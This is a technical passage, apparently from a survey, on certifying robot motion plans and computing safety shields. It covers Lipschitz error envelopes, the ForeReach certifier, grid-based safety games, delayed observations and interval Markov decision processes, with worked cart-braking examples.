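where $z$ is a pair of state and command, $r_0$ is any smooth model error that fits the data, and $e_k$ selects one component of the state. The function $\phi$ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at the untested pair and 0 at every measured one. The construction needs only a small region around one planned state that contains no measurement and that the plan does not visit again. More data can shrink this region, but a finite data set leaves some space around every state that it does not contain exactly.

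Huang and colleagues call the result a trilemma. Once a plan reaches a state with no measurement nearby, a deterministic certifier can have at most two of these properties:

- Its tube contains the robot's path for every model error it allows for.
- Its tube has a finite width.
- It assumes nothing about the model error away from the measurements.

A useful guarantee requires the first two, so engineers have to make an assumption. If they use an additive disturbance set fitted to tests, they already assume that the error in untested states stays within that set.

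### The width that remains under a smoothness bound

A common assumption is that the model error changes gradually. Suppose the cart's speed error can change by at most 0.1 m/s for each 1 m/s of speed. The nearest measurement to 1.7 m/s is at 1.5 m/s, where the error was zero, so the error at 1.7 m/s is at most 0.02 m/s. The two carts still fit the same data, but their speeds now differ by at most 0.04 m/s after the step. If they then leave the untested region and drive for ten steps of 0.1 s, they end up as much as 4 cm apart, so a sound tube must extend at least 2 cm to each side.

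For model errors with bounded size, slope and curvature, Huang and colleagues derive the lower limit

$$\rho \;\ge\; a\,\|P\,G\,e_k\| - C a^2.$$

Here $\rho$ is half the width of the tube at the end of the plan, $P$ selects the coordinates that matter for safety, and $G$ describes how a small difference just after the untested step grows or shrinks by the end. The constant $C$ accounts for the curvature of the dynamics and is zero for a linear model. In the cart example, $\|P\,G\,e_k\|$ is 1 second and $a$ is 0.02 m/s, which gives the 2 cm.

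The necessary width depends on both the plan and the data. A motion that amplifies small differences needs a wider tube, while measurements close to the planned states reduce the necessary width. Halving the radius of the untested region halves the largest possible bump if the slope bound is the tighter limit, and quarters it if the curvature bound is tighter. Huang and colleagues evaluated the formula on a simulated car with six state variables, for 64 combinations of time step and state component. The lower limit was positive in every case, and its largest value was about 4 cm.

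### How ForeReach certifies a plan

ForeReach, the certifier that Huang and colleagues propose, requires engineers to supply a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the model error can change. For every component $k$ of the error and any two state-command pairs $z$ and $z'$, it requires

$$|r_k(z) - r_k(z')| \le \sum_{\ell} L_{k\ell}\, |z_\ell - z'_\ell|.$$

Each number $L_{k\ell}$ is the largest permitted change in error component $k$ per unit change in component $\ell$ of the state or command. The bound must hold throughout the certification domain, a region of states and commands that contains all the measurements.

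With this bound, each measurement also limits the error at other points. If $\tilde r_i$ is the error measured at $z_i$ and the noise is at most $\sigma$, then in one dimension

$$\max_i \big[\tilde r_i - \sigma - L|z - z_i|\big] \;\le\; r(z) \;\le\; \min_i \big[\tilde r_i + \sigma + L|z - z_i|\big].$$

This range is the error envelope. Suppose engineers measured an error of 0.2 at $z = 1.0$ and 0.4 at $z = 2.2$, with a noise bound of 0.05 and a slope bound of 0.5. At $z = 2.0$, the measurement at 1.0 limits the error to within 0.05 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.55 of 0.2, or [−0.35, 0.75]. The measurement at 2.2 limits it to within 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15 of 0.4, or [0.25, 0.55]. The true error must lie in both intervals, so the envelope is [0.25, 0.55]. At $z = 6.0$, far from both measurements, the same calculation gives [−1.55, 2.35].

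During propagation the state is uncertain too, so ForeReach computes an error envelope for the whole set of possible states, using the largest distance from any state in the set to each measurement. If $z$ can be anywhere between 1.9 and 2.1, the envelope widens to [0.2, 0.6]. At each step, ForeReach passes the current set of states through the nominal model, adds an allowance for the model's nonlinearity, and adds the error envelope. The result, stored as a zonotope, is the starting set for the next step.

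ForeReach declines to certify a plan for any of three reasons:

- Two measurements differ by more than the Lipschitz bound and the noise allow.
- The set of possible states and commands leaves the certification domain, or ForeReach cannot find a finite allowance for the model's nonlinearity.
- The tube reaches the end of the plan but comes too close to an obstacle at some step.

If none of these occurs and the supplied bounds are correct, the robot's path stays inside the tube and avoids the obstacles.

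A correct Lipschitz bound is hard to find. Huang and colleagues suggest deriving it from equations whose parameters lie in known intervals, or from a learned error model with a proven slope bound and a separate bound on the error that model misses. They could calculate the bound in their benchmarks because they had written the formula for the model error themselves. Wider parameter intervals make the bound safer but reduce permissiveness. In a well-sampled region, ForeReach certified 99.3% of the safe plans when the simulated car's design parameters could vary by 5%, and 87.0% when they could vary by 20%.

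### Why data can refute a slope bound but not confirm it

ForeReach's consistency test compares every pair of measurements. In one dimension, it rejects the supplied bound if

$$|\tilde r_i - \tilde r_j| > L\,|z_i - z_j| + 2\sigma$$

for any pair. The noise counts twice because both measurements may be wrong by $\sigma$. In the example above, the measured errors differ by 0.2, while the right-hand side is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the bound passes.

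Any slope bound above about 0.083 would also pass the test. If engineers declared 0.1 instead of 0.5, the envelope at $z = 2.0$ would shrink to [0.33, 0.35]. The correct bound allows an error of 0.5 at that point, which is far outside the smaller envelope, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

More measurements make the test stricter, but passing it never proves the bound. Huang and colleagues show this by adding another bump between the measurements, steep enough to violate any declared bound on the slope. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) uses statistics to show that, unless the samples cover every point, they can provide only a lower confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant, not an upper bound.

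Engineers can still estimate the slope. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) uses the steepest slope between any two samples after subtracting the noise, which is 0.083 for the two measurements above. The estimate's guarantee is probabilistic and, like the coverage bounds for fitted uncertainty sets, applies only to new samples from the same distribution.

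### Results on simulated plans

Huang and colleagues tested ForeReach on a simulated point mass and the six-state car. The car's nominal model omits the loss of turning as the tires approach their grip limit. The measured hard turns were all in one direction. Supported plans turned hard in that direction, and unsupported plans turned hard in the other. Each plan lasted 1.2 seconds.

The table compares ForeReach with four other ways to bound the error, using 25 and 400 noise-free measurements. Coverage is the share of completed tubes that contained the car's whole path. Certified recall is the share of safe plans that received a certificate.

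| Method | Coverage, unsupported plans (25 → 400 samples) | Certified recall, supported plans (25 → 400 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| ForeReach | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.490 → 0.983 |
| One bound for all states | 0.422 → 0.045 | 0.066 → 0.980 |
| One bound per region | 0.422 → 0.902 | 0.066 → 0.070 |
| Gaussian process, two standard deviations | 0.065 → 0.015 | 0.964 → 1.000 |
| Older Lipschitz reachability method | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |

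The single global bound performed worse on unsupported plans as the data grew. The extra measurements all came from the sampled direction, so the method narrowed its tube without new evidence about turns in the other direction. An engineer who checked only supported plans would have seen recall rise to 0.980 and concluded that the method had improved. On the point mass, the global bound certified every unsupported plan, and half of those plans hit an obstacle.

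ForeReach has perfect coverage on unsupported plans mostly because it declines most of them, and declined plans don't count towards coverage. With 400 measurements, 94.7% of unsupported plans left the certification domain before ForeReach had completed a tube. The other 5.3% had sound tubes that came too close to an obstacle, so ForeReach certified none of the unsupported plans.

Where the measurements were taken mattered as much as how many there were. In a further test, a learned policy produced 20-step plans. With 400 measurements on a fixed grid, ForeReach certified 69.5% of the safe plans. When Huang and colleagues placed the same number of measurements along the routes the policy used, the share certified rose to 97.1%. The method also needs an accurate nominal model. Degrading the car's model by 1.4% was enough to reduce certified recall on supported plans to one half, though the point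 mass tolerated 16.6%.

These results assume a valid Lipschitz bound. Huang and colleagues tested an invalid one, using a model error that was flat at the low speeds where they had measurements and grew at higher speeds. Its steepest slope was about 32 times the declared bound. The consistency test found no contradiction, and ForeReach certified a plan that took the system into an obstacle. Three standard slope estimators returned zero on the same data. When the measurements contained noise, the test again found no contradiction, but the noise widened the tube enough that ForeReach did not certify a plan. Even after they halved the declared bound, the test rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

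### How far the limit applies to a shield with feedback

All these experiments simulate fixed, open-loop plans, whose commands do not change in response to what the robot does. A shield measures the state again at every step and can change the next command. Huang and colleagues' proof does not cover feedback policies.

The argument about a single step also applies to a shield. When the cart is about to enter the untested speed, both versions of it have produced the same measurements, including those from the current run, so the shield has to make the same decision for both. If nothing limits the error, one version may be moving too fast a step later for any command to stop it in time. A shield therefore also needs an assumption about untested states. Feedback can help only after that step. In the smooth example, the shield can measure the speed difference of 0.04 m/s at the next step and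 correct it, whereas a fixed plan lets it cause a 4 cm difference in position.

Control theorists have calculated how much uncertainty feedback can handle in a simple class of systems,

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + u_t + w_{t+1},$$

where $w$ is a bounded disturbance and $f$ is unknown apart from a limit $L$ on its slope over long distances. The controller can learn while it runs by estimating $f$ from the nearest state it has already visited. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, reports an exact threshold for a one-dimensional state. If $L$ is below $3/2 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.91, one feedback law keeps the state bounded for every such $f$. At or above the threshold, every feedback law fails for some $f$.

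*A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) extends this result to states with several components. The threshold is at least 1.4 in two dimensions but below 1.15 in 100, and it approaches 1 as the dimension grows. With a nominal model, the controller can cancel the known part of $f$, so the limit applies only to the slope of the model error.

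A longer control period also reduces what feedback can do. For continuous-time systems whose unknown dynamics grow at a rate of up to $L$ per second, Guo reports that a single controller can work for all of them if $L$ times the control period is below about 1.39, and that none can if the product exceeds 7.53. With the cart's period of 0.1 s, these limits correspond to rates of about 14 and 75 per second.

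These thresholds are optimistic for a shield. They concern whether the state stays bounded, and a robot whose state stays bounded can still hit a wall before it settles. They also assume that the controller can change every component of the state by any amount, but a robot's motors and brakes have limits.

### A robot with an oily wheel

A hardware experiment shows that feedback may not prevent a collision when the error exceeds its assumed bound. In *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used neural networks to steer a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to two regions in order while avoiding three obstacles. The networks chose each command from the robot's current state. The researchers computed reachable sets from a simulator, using 600,000 sampled states and assuming a disturbance of at most 0.002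 in each state component. Based on these sets, the robot had a probability of at least 0.98 of completing the task.

The real robot completed the task in all 11 normal runs, although some paths went slightly outside the computed sets. Wang and colleagues suggest that localization and model errors were likely causes. Eleven successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 24%, so they are weak evidence for the calculated probability.

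Wang and colleagues then put oil on one wheel. In the run they report, the robot left the computed sets and hit an obstacle.

The oil also shows a limit of Lipschitz bounds, which relate one robot's model errors at different states. Oil changes the error at states that engineers have already tested. Unless the model includes wheel slip as a variable, measurements taken with dry wheels do not bound the error with an oily one, however densely they cover the robot's positions and speeds. The robot had no shield, and nothing checked during the run whether its position was still inside the computed sets. It left the sets before the collision, so such a check could have detected the problem, but the experiment does not show whether the robot could still have stopped in time.

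## Computing a worst-case shield on a grid of states

If a robot has finitely many states, a program can find in advance the states from which the robot can avoid failure, whatever the disturbance does. A cart's distance and speed can take infinitely many values, so engineers first divide the state space into cells. One cell might hold all states with a distance between 0.6 and 0.7 m and a speed between 1.4 and 1.5 m/s. The program treats each cell as a single state, determines which actions are safe there, and stores them in a table that the shield uses while the robot runs.

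### The game between shield and disturbance

The computation is a safety game, like the one that Alshiekh and colleagues solved for the water tank. In each turn the shield picks an action, and an opponent then picks the next cell from those the robot could reach. The opponent represents the disturbance and also the robot's unknown position within its cell. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, solve such a game for a wheeled robot with bounded disturbances. The procedure is as follows:

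1. Divide the state space into cells and choose a finite list of actions.
2. For each cell and action, list every cell the robot could reach in one step, from any state in the cell and under any disturbance within the bound.
3. Delete every cell that contains a failure state.
4. Delete every action that could lead to a deleted cell.
5. Delete every cell that has no actions left, and repeat from step 4 until nothing changes.

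Let $\hat G$ be the set of cells without failure states and $\hat F(q,u)$ the list of successors of cell $q$ under action $u$. The program starts with $S_0 = \hat G$ and computes

$$S_{i+1} = S_i \cap \{\, q \;:\; \exists\, u \ \ \hat F(q,u) \subseteq S_i \,\}.$$

The sets can only shrink, and the number of cells is finite, so eventually a round deletes nothing. The remaining set $S^*$ is unchanged by that round, so it is a fixed point, and it is the largest one inside $\hat G$. In each cell $q$ of $S^*$, the shield allows the actions $u$ for which $\hat F(q,u) \subseteq S^*$.

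Safety follows from the same step-by-step argument as for the robust safe set. The list covers every disturbance within the bound, so an allowed action can lead only to listed cells, all of which belong to $S^*$. A robot that starts in $S^*$ therefore stays there.

The shield is also maximally permissive for the grid, since the program deletes an action only if the opponent could use it to force a failure. It may not be maximally permissive for the robot, because a grid can miss a safe strategy that exists, as Corsi and colleagues point out. They add that smaller cells reduce this problem but make the shield take longer to compute.

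A program can avoid checking the whole grid in every round by keeping a list of states that have no actions left and re-examining only the states that can lead to them. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) use this method in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*.

### One cell of the cart's grid

The cart starts in the cell that covers distances of 0.6 to 0.7 m from the wall and speeds of 1.4 to 1.5 m/s. Each cell includes its lower limits but not its upper ones. If the cart coasts for 0.1 s without disturbance, its speed stays the same and it moves 0.14 to 0.15 m closer to the wall. Its new distance is between 0.45 and 0.56 m, so it could end up in either of two cells.

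With an acceleration error of up to 1 m/s² in either direction, the new speed is between 1.3 and 1.6 m/s, which covers three speed ranges. The distance is between 0.445 and 0.565 m, which still covers two distance ranges. The cart can reach all six combinations, and the shield may allow coasting only if all six cells remain after the deletions.

On a grid this coarse, even full braking from the cell is unsafe. The table shows the worst case, in which the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4. In each row, the cart starts at the lowest distance and highest speed in its cell.

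| Cell before braking | Worst case after 0.1 s | Cell that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 m, 1.4–1.5 m/s | 0.465 m, 1.2 m/s | 0.4–0.5 m, 1.1–1.2 m/s |
| 0.4–0.5 m, 1.1–1.2 m/s | 0.295 m, 0.9 m/s | 0.2–0.3 m, 0.8–0.9 m/s |
| 0.2–0.3 m, 0.8–0.9 m/s | 0.125 m, 0.6 m/s | 0.1–0.2 m, 0.5–0.6 m/s |
| 0.1–0.2 m, 0.5–0.6 m/s | 0.055 m, 0.3 m/s | 0–0.1 m, 0.2–0.3 m/s |

The last cell contains the wall, at distance zero, so the program deletes it at the start. The program then deletes the cells above it in the table, and deletes the original cell after at most four rounds. Coasting or accelerating would only bring the cart closer to the wall at a higher speed.

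The real cart would have stopped safely, because it needs at most 0.375 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. Rounding on the grid loses 24 cm over the four steps, because after each step the program places the cart at the edge of its cell nearest the wall. With 1 cm distance cells, the same calculation ends with the cart at rest at least 20 cm from the wall.

### Listing every successor

For the cart, simple arithmetic gives the exact range of next states. For most robots, a program cannot solve the equations exactly for a whole cell, so it computes a larger set guaranteed to contain every next state. Using a larger set can make the shield more conservative, but the proof would be invalid if any next state were missing.

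One way to obtain such a set is a growth bound, which limits how far apart two motions can drift during a step. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, simulate the nominal model once from the center of the cell and place a box around the result. The distance $\rho$ that the box extends to each side starts at $r$, the extent of the cell itself, and grows during the step:

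$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = L(u)\,\rho + w, \qquad \rho(0) = r.$$

The vector $w$ bounds the disturbance, which may vary during the step. The matrix $L(u)$ bounds how strongly each state variable affects the rate of change of the others under action $u$. The value of $\rho$ at the end of the step gives the size of the box.

For the cart, $r$ is 0.05 m and 0.05 m/s. The only nonzero entry in $L$ is 1, because the distance changes at a rate equal to the speed. Over the step, the acceleration error increases the box's half-width in speed from 0.05 to 0.15 m/s. The average is 0.1 m/s, so in 0.1 s the half-width in distance grows by 0.01 m, to 0.06 m. Coasting takes the center of the cell to 0.505 m and 1.45 m/s, so the box runs from 0.445 to 0.565 m and from 1.3 to 1.6 m/s. This matches the direct calculation. For nonlinear robots, the box is usually larger than the true set.

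Interval arithmetic is a more general tool that calculates with ranges instead of numbers. Subtracting 0.1 × [1.4, 1.5] from [0.6, 0.7] gives [0.45, 0.56], the cart's range of distances without disturbance. The method can overestimate the range when a variable appears more than once, because it treats each appearance as independent. For $x$ in [0.6, 0.7], it evaluates $x - x$ as [−0.1, 0.1] instead of zero. Reissig and colleagues suggest using interval arithmetic to find the entries of $L$ automatically.

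The problem may have a solution only with a tighter bound. Reissig and colleagues computed a controller for a simulated vehicle in a maze, using a grid of about 91,000 cells and 49 actions. With a separate growth bound for each action, the grid had 37.3 million transitions and the program found a controller. A single bound for all actions produced 43.3 million transitions, only 16% more, but the problem then had no solution.

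Reissig and colleagues use closed cells, which share their edges, and list every cell that the box touches. For the cart, this raises the counts from two to six and from six to ten. They also cover everything outside the grid with unbounded cells that have no actions, so a safety game treats leaving the grid as a failure.

### Carrying the result back to the robot

The proof needs a precise link between the grid and the continuous robot. Reissig and colleagues call this link a feedback refinement relation. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) gives a compact definition for the case where each state $x$ belongs to exactly one cell $H(x)$. Let $F(x,u)$ be the set of all states the robot could reach from $x$ with action $u$. For every state $x$ and every action $u$ that the grid offers in $H(x)$, the robot must be able to carry out $u$ in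 $x$, and

$$H(F(x,u)) \subseteq \hat F(H(x),u).$$

The grid lists every cell the robot could enter. Reissig and colleagues prove that any controller that meets its specification on the grid also meets it on the robot.

Older relations between a grid and a robot allow the two to use different actions. The resulting controller may need the robot's exact state and may have to run the whole grid model internally, with millions of states and billions of transitions. A feedback refinement relation requires the same action on both sides, so the shield only needs to find the robot's current cell and look up the allowed actions. Reissig and colleagues also prove the converse, that the relation must hold if every controller for the grid works on the robot in this simple way. The software tool SCOTS automates the construction, and Corsi and colleagues built their shield in a similar tool, Mascot-SDS.

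The relation covers only model errors within the uncertainty set and only states at decision times. A cart that moves 15 cm between decisions could therefore pass through a thin obstacle without being inside it at any decision time. To prevent this, engineers can enlarge the failure set by the distance the robot can travel in one step.

### Rules that depend on the past

For a temporal-logic rule, the program solves the same game on pairs $(q, z)$ of a cell and a state of the rule's automaton. If the robot can move from $q$ to $q'$ and that move takes the automaton from $z$ to $z'$, the program lists $(q', z')$ as a successor of $(q, z)$. At the start, it also deletes the pairs in which the automaton has accepted a bad prefix.

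Suppose the cart must brake for at least 0.3 s once it starts braking. The automaton has three states for normal operation, which record whether the cart is free to choose, has braked for one step or has braked for two. A fourth state records a violation. The game therefore has three times as many usable states as the grid alone. Wherever the cart has braked for only one or two steps, the program deletes coasting and accelerating from the available actions. If a cell lies partly inside a region that the rule mentions, the program must list successors for both the inside and outside cases.

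Limits on speed or acceleration can also depend on history when the grid contains only positions. Two successive positions determine a speed, and three determine an acceleration. Cano and colleagues call a rule that involves $k+1$ successive states a rule of order $k$. They show that a shield needs to remember only the last $k$ states, because the proposed action supplies the next one, and that fewer are not enough in general. An acceleration limit has order 2, so with 1,000 position cells it can require up to a million pairs of remembered positions.

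Such limits can make otherwise safe states unsafe. In an example by Cano and colleagues, a car on a road between two walls can avoid both walls from any starting point, despite a bounded disturbance. When its acceleration is limited, some positions near a wall become unsafe if the car arrives too fast, because it cannot brake hard enough.

### Successors sampled from a simulator

Computing a guaranteed list of successors can take far longer than solving the game. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) replace this computation with simulation. They place a regular pattern of starting points in each cell, simulate every action from each point and list the cells in which the simulations end. They also sample any random effects in the model, or use the worst value when they know it.

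The list may then be incomplete. If the cart coasts from the center of its cell with an acceleration error of −1, 0 or +1 m/s², it ends at 0.51, 0.505 or 0.50 m. All three positions fall in the 0.5 to 0.6 m range, so these simulations miss the three possible cells closer to the wall. The shield could allow coasting even if those cells were unsafe.

Brorholt and colleagues compared sampling with JuliaReach, a tool that computes sets guaranteed to contain every next state. Their main example, which had two state variables, was a simulated ball that a controller has to keep bouncing. They tested a shield by running it with a policy that chose actions at random, typically for a million episodes.

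| Cells | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Tests found an unsafe run |
| 0.9 million | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| 3.6 million | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Could not show that the starting state is safe |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

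Sampling was about 130 times faster than the guaranteed method on the same grid, and the two methods produced largely the same shield. The sampled shields also passed their tests on three other models: a car following another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. For each shield that passed, Brorholt and colleagues report with 99% confidence that the probability of a safe run is at least 99.9995%.

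This is a statistical result about the tested policy in the simulator, whereas the guaranteed shield's guarantee holds for any policy and every disturbance in its model. A policy trained to maximize reward might visit an overlooked transition more often than a random one. The tests also used the simulator that had produced the shield, so they could not reveal errors in that simulator.

A shield can pass such tests even when its list of successors is clearly incomplete. For the voltage converter on a grid of 310,000 cells, sampling two points per dimension gave a shield that passed. With three or four points, the program found more successors and no safe strategy from the starting state. The converter may still have been safe, because a coarse grid exaggerates the danger, but the first shield existed only because the samples had missed some transitions.

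### Delayed and inexact observations

The game so far assumes that the shield knows the robot's current cell, but sensing and communication take time. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) adds a worst-case delay of $\delta$ steps to the game. When the shield chooses an action, it knows the state from $\delta$ steps ago and the $\delta$ actions it has sent since. These actions could have taken the robot to any of several states. The shield must choose an action that allows it to keep the robot safe whichever of these states the robot is in, even though later observations will also be delayed.

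The shield's table therefore needs an entry for each combination of an old state and a queue of actions. With three actions and a delay of three steps, each state has 27 possible queues. Cano Córdoba and colleagues first solve the game with no delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. If a state is unsafe with a short delay, it is also unsafe with a longer one, so the program can drop it before continuing. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the delay. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a state's controllability as the longest delay under which the state is still safe.

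The undelayed game can classify unsafe states as safe even when its disturbance bound is enlarged to cover how far the robot can move during the delay. Suppose a robot on a narrow bridge is always near one of the two edges. It must step away from that edge or it will fall, and after each step a gust can leave it near either edge. A shield that observes the robot's current position can always choose the correct step, so both positions are safe in the undelayed game. With a delay of one step, the shield has no measurement of where the last gust left the robot, and either step could make it fall. The gust already covers every position error that the delay could cause, but in the undelayed game the shield still observes the gust's result before it acts.

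Reissig and colleagues prove the same point for measurement errors with a four-state example. The sensor can confuse two of the states, which require different actions to reach a target. If the model accounts for the error only by enlarging the set of successors, the program finds a controller that appears to work. But on the real system, the sensor can keep reporting the wrong state, so the controller repeats the wrong action forever.

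The correct method is to enlarge each cell by the measurement error. If the speed measurement can be wrong by 0.02 m/s, a reading between 1.4 and 1.5 m/s can come from any true speed between 1.38 and 1.52 m/s, so the program must compute successors for that whole range. Neighboring cells then overlap, and near an edge the allowed actions must be safe whichever cell the sensor reports.

If engineers treat a delay as a measurement error in this way, the shield does not use the commands it has already sent. Suppose the latest observation of the cart is 0.1 s old and showed a speed of 1.5 m/s. If the shield has since sent a braking command, the cart now moves at between 1.0 and 1.2 m/s. If it sent an acceleration of 2 m/s², the speed is between 1.6 and 1.8 m/s. A shield that does not store the command has to allow for every speed from 1.0 to 1.8 m/s.

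Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with cars they had modified to drive recklessly. At an intersection, the shielded car avoided every collision in the tested scenarios, but it braked earlier as the delay grew. Longer delays also made the shield switch on and off more often, because it guarded against moves by the other car that often did not happen.

In a second scenario, with pedestrians, the car never violated the safety rule, but it sometimes entered a state where the shield allowed no action. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to discretization errors. It could not have happened if the grid's transitions had included every possible successor. They had designed the transitions by hand, with exaggerated acceleration and weakened braking, but these still did not cover everything the simulator did.

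### Run times and the limit on dimensions

The published run times come from different computers and tasks, so they show only rough orders of magnitude. The two examples by Reissig and colleagues have goals as well as safety rules, but they use the same kind of grid.

| Work | Model | Grid | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reissig and colleagues | Vehicle in a maze, 3 state variables, no disturbance | 91,000 cells | 3 s |
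| Reissig and colleagues | Aircraft landing, 3 state variables, errors in thrust, angle and measurements | 9.3 million cells | 12 min |
| Corsi and colleagues | Wheeled robot, 3 state variables, bounded disturbance | Cells of 6 cm × 6 cm × 0.2 rad | 19 min |
| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | Two cars, 4 state variables | 1.1 million states | 13 s with a delay of 0.5 s, 167 s with 1.5 s |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Oil pump, sampled successors | 1.1 million cells | 5 h 23 min |

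In the aircraft example, the program took 674 seconds to compute the list of successors and only 26 seconds to solve the game. The list has 9.38 billion entries, an average of about 50 for each pair of cell and action.

Corsi and colleagues' 19 minutes cover many shields, because their robot discovers obstacles as it drives. Even their coarsest grid has 400 positions that might contain an obstacle, which gives $2^{400}$ possible maps, so they compute one shield in advance for each possible obstacle cell. During operation, they keep only the actions that every visible obstacle's shield allows, then delete states that have no actions left. The robot uses the old shield until the new one covers its position. The old shield treats everything beyond the robot's field of view as an obstacle, so it remains safe as long as no obstacle moves.

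In the simulations, the robot never collided but sometimes got stuck. Updating the shield was up to five times faster than recomputing it, but still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. The model's control step is 0.1 s, so the slower updates would take too long.

Smaller cells require more computation because the grid has more of them and each can lead to more cells. Halving both cell widths in the cart's grid quadruples the number of cells. Coasting from the smaller cell at 0.60 to 0.65 m and 1.40 to 1.45 m/s can lead to 10 cells, compared with 6 from the original cell, because the disturbance now spans more of them. If other cells behave similarly, the list of transitions grows almost sevenfold.

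The number of state variables matters most. The aircraft's grid has 210 divisions in each of three dimensions. With six state variables, the same resolution would require about 86 trillion cells. Reissig and colleagues expect this rapid growth in any method that relies on a grid. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 state variables, a position and a speed for each joint. Even with only ten divisions per variable, its grid would have 100 trillion cells, which would take 100 terabytes to store at one byte each.

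## Computing a shield when transition probabilities are known only as intervals

On a worst-case grid, a single rare outcome can rule out an action. If a wheel slips once in 10,000 steps and a slip near the wall causes a collision, the shield blocks every action near the wall, even if engineers would accept that risk. A probabilistic shield only has to keep the chance of failure below a threshold, such as 5%. Computing it requires the probability of every outcome, which engineers can only estimate from a limited number of trials.

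### Markov decision processes with uncertain probabilities

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions and a probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ takes the robot from state $s$ to state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

An interval MDP gives a lower limit $\check P$ and an upper limit $\hat P$ for each probability. An action in a state then has a whole set of possible distributions over next states,

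$$\mathcal{P}(s,a) = \Big\{\, \mu \;:\; \sum_{s'} \mu(s') = 1,\ \ \check P(s,a,s') \le \mu(s') \le \hat P(s,a,s') \,\Big\}.$$

In a robust MDP, the general case, $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ can be any set of distributions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues treat it as a game in which the policy picks an action and an adversary picks the distribution from $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ that makes failure most likely. A policy is safe if its failure probability stays below the threshold against every adversary.

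The adversary may pick a different distribution each time the robot returns to a state, so the guarantee also covers a probability that drifts as the battery drains, as long as it stays inside its interval. The adversary picks independently for each state and action, which keeps the computation manageable but can make the shield more conservative.

### From a noisy robot to an interval model

A real robot has continuous states, so engineers first have to turn it into a finite model. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, do this for linear systems,

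$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + q_k + w_k,$$

where $q_k$ is a known disturbance and $w_k$ is random noise with an unknown distribution, such as turbulence acting on a drone. The construction has five steps:

1. Divide a bounded part of the state space into regions, and add one state for everything outside it.
2. Give each action a target point. When the robot takes the action, a controller calculates the command that would bring it exactly to that point if there were no noise.
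3. Offer the action in a region only if the controller can do this from every state in the region without exceeding the robot's limits.
4. Add each recorded noise sample to the target point, and count how many of the results fall in each region.
5. Turn each count into an interval.

The next state is always the target point plus noise, so its distribution is the same wherever in the region the robot starts. But if we count where a robot goes from each cell, the results depend on where in the cell the trials start. If most trials start at the far edge of the cart's cell, which spans 0.6 to 0.7 m, the counts understate the danger to a cart that enters at the near edge.

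However, the controller must be able to set every state variable. If a drone's state is its position and velocity, one thrust command cannot set both in a single step. Badings and colleagues therefore combine two steps into one action, so that two commands determine the two values. The cart would need the same change.

The program then computes the highest achievable probability of success twice, once using the worst transition probabilities in the intervals and once using the best. If the first result is high enough, the controller is ready. If even the second is too low, more data will not help. Otherwise, Badings and colleagues collect more noise samples to narrow the intervals and repeat the calculation.

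The method assumes that the noise at each step is independent of the noise before it. A sloping floor breaks this assumption. Suppose half of all floors push the cart towards the wall and half push it away, and each run takes place on one floor. With independent noise, the chance of ten pushes in a row towards the wall would be 1 in 1,024, but the true chance is 1 in 2. A persistent error like this belongs in the robot's state or in a worst-case disturbance set.

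### Intervals from counts

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard method for estimating a probability from counts. Suppose $k$ of $n$ trials led to a particular next state, and the interval may miss the true probability with a chance of at most $\tau$. Its ends are

$$\check P = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\big(\tfrac{\tau}{2};\, k,\, n-k+1\big), \qquad \hat P = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\big(1-\tfrac{\tau}{2};\, k+1,\, n-k\big),$$

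where $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative function. The lower end is 0 if $k = 0$, and the upper end is 1 if $k = n$.

The upper end of the interval is the probability at which the chance of a count of $k$ or less is $\tau/2$. For three failures in 100 trials and $\tau$ = 5%, the upper end is 8.5%, because a robot that fails 8.5% of the time has a 2.5% chance of failing at most three times in 100 trials.

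Suppose the shield may allow an action only if its failure probability is at most 5%. Three failures in 100 trials and 30 in 1,000 both give an estimate of 3%, but the first interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5% and the second from 2.0% to 4.3%. The shield blocks the action after 100 trials and allows it after 1,000.

A shield depends on many intervals, and all of them have to be correct. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error among all transitions. For a model with 1,000 transitions and 95% overall confidence, this leaves each interval a 0.005% chance of missing the true probability. The last column of the table shows the effect.

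| Trials | Failures | 95% interval for a single transition | Upper end when 1,000 transitions share the 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 16% |
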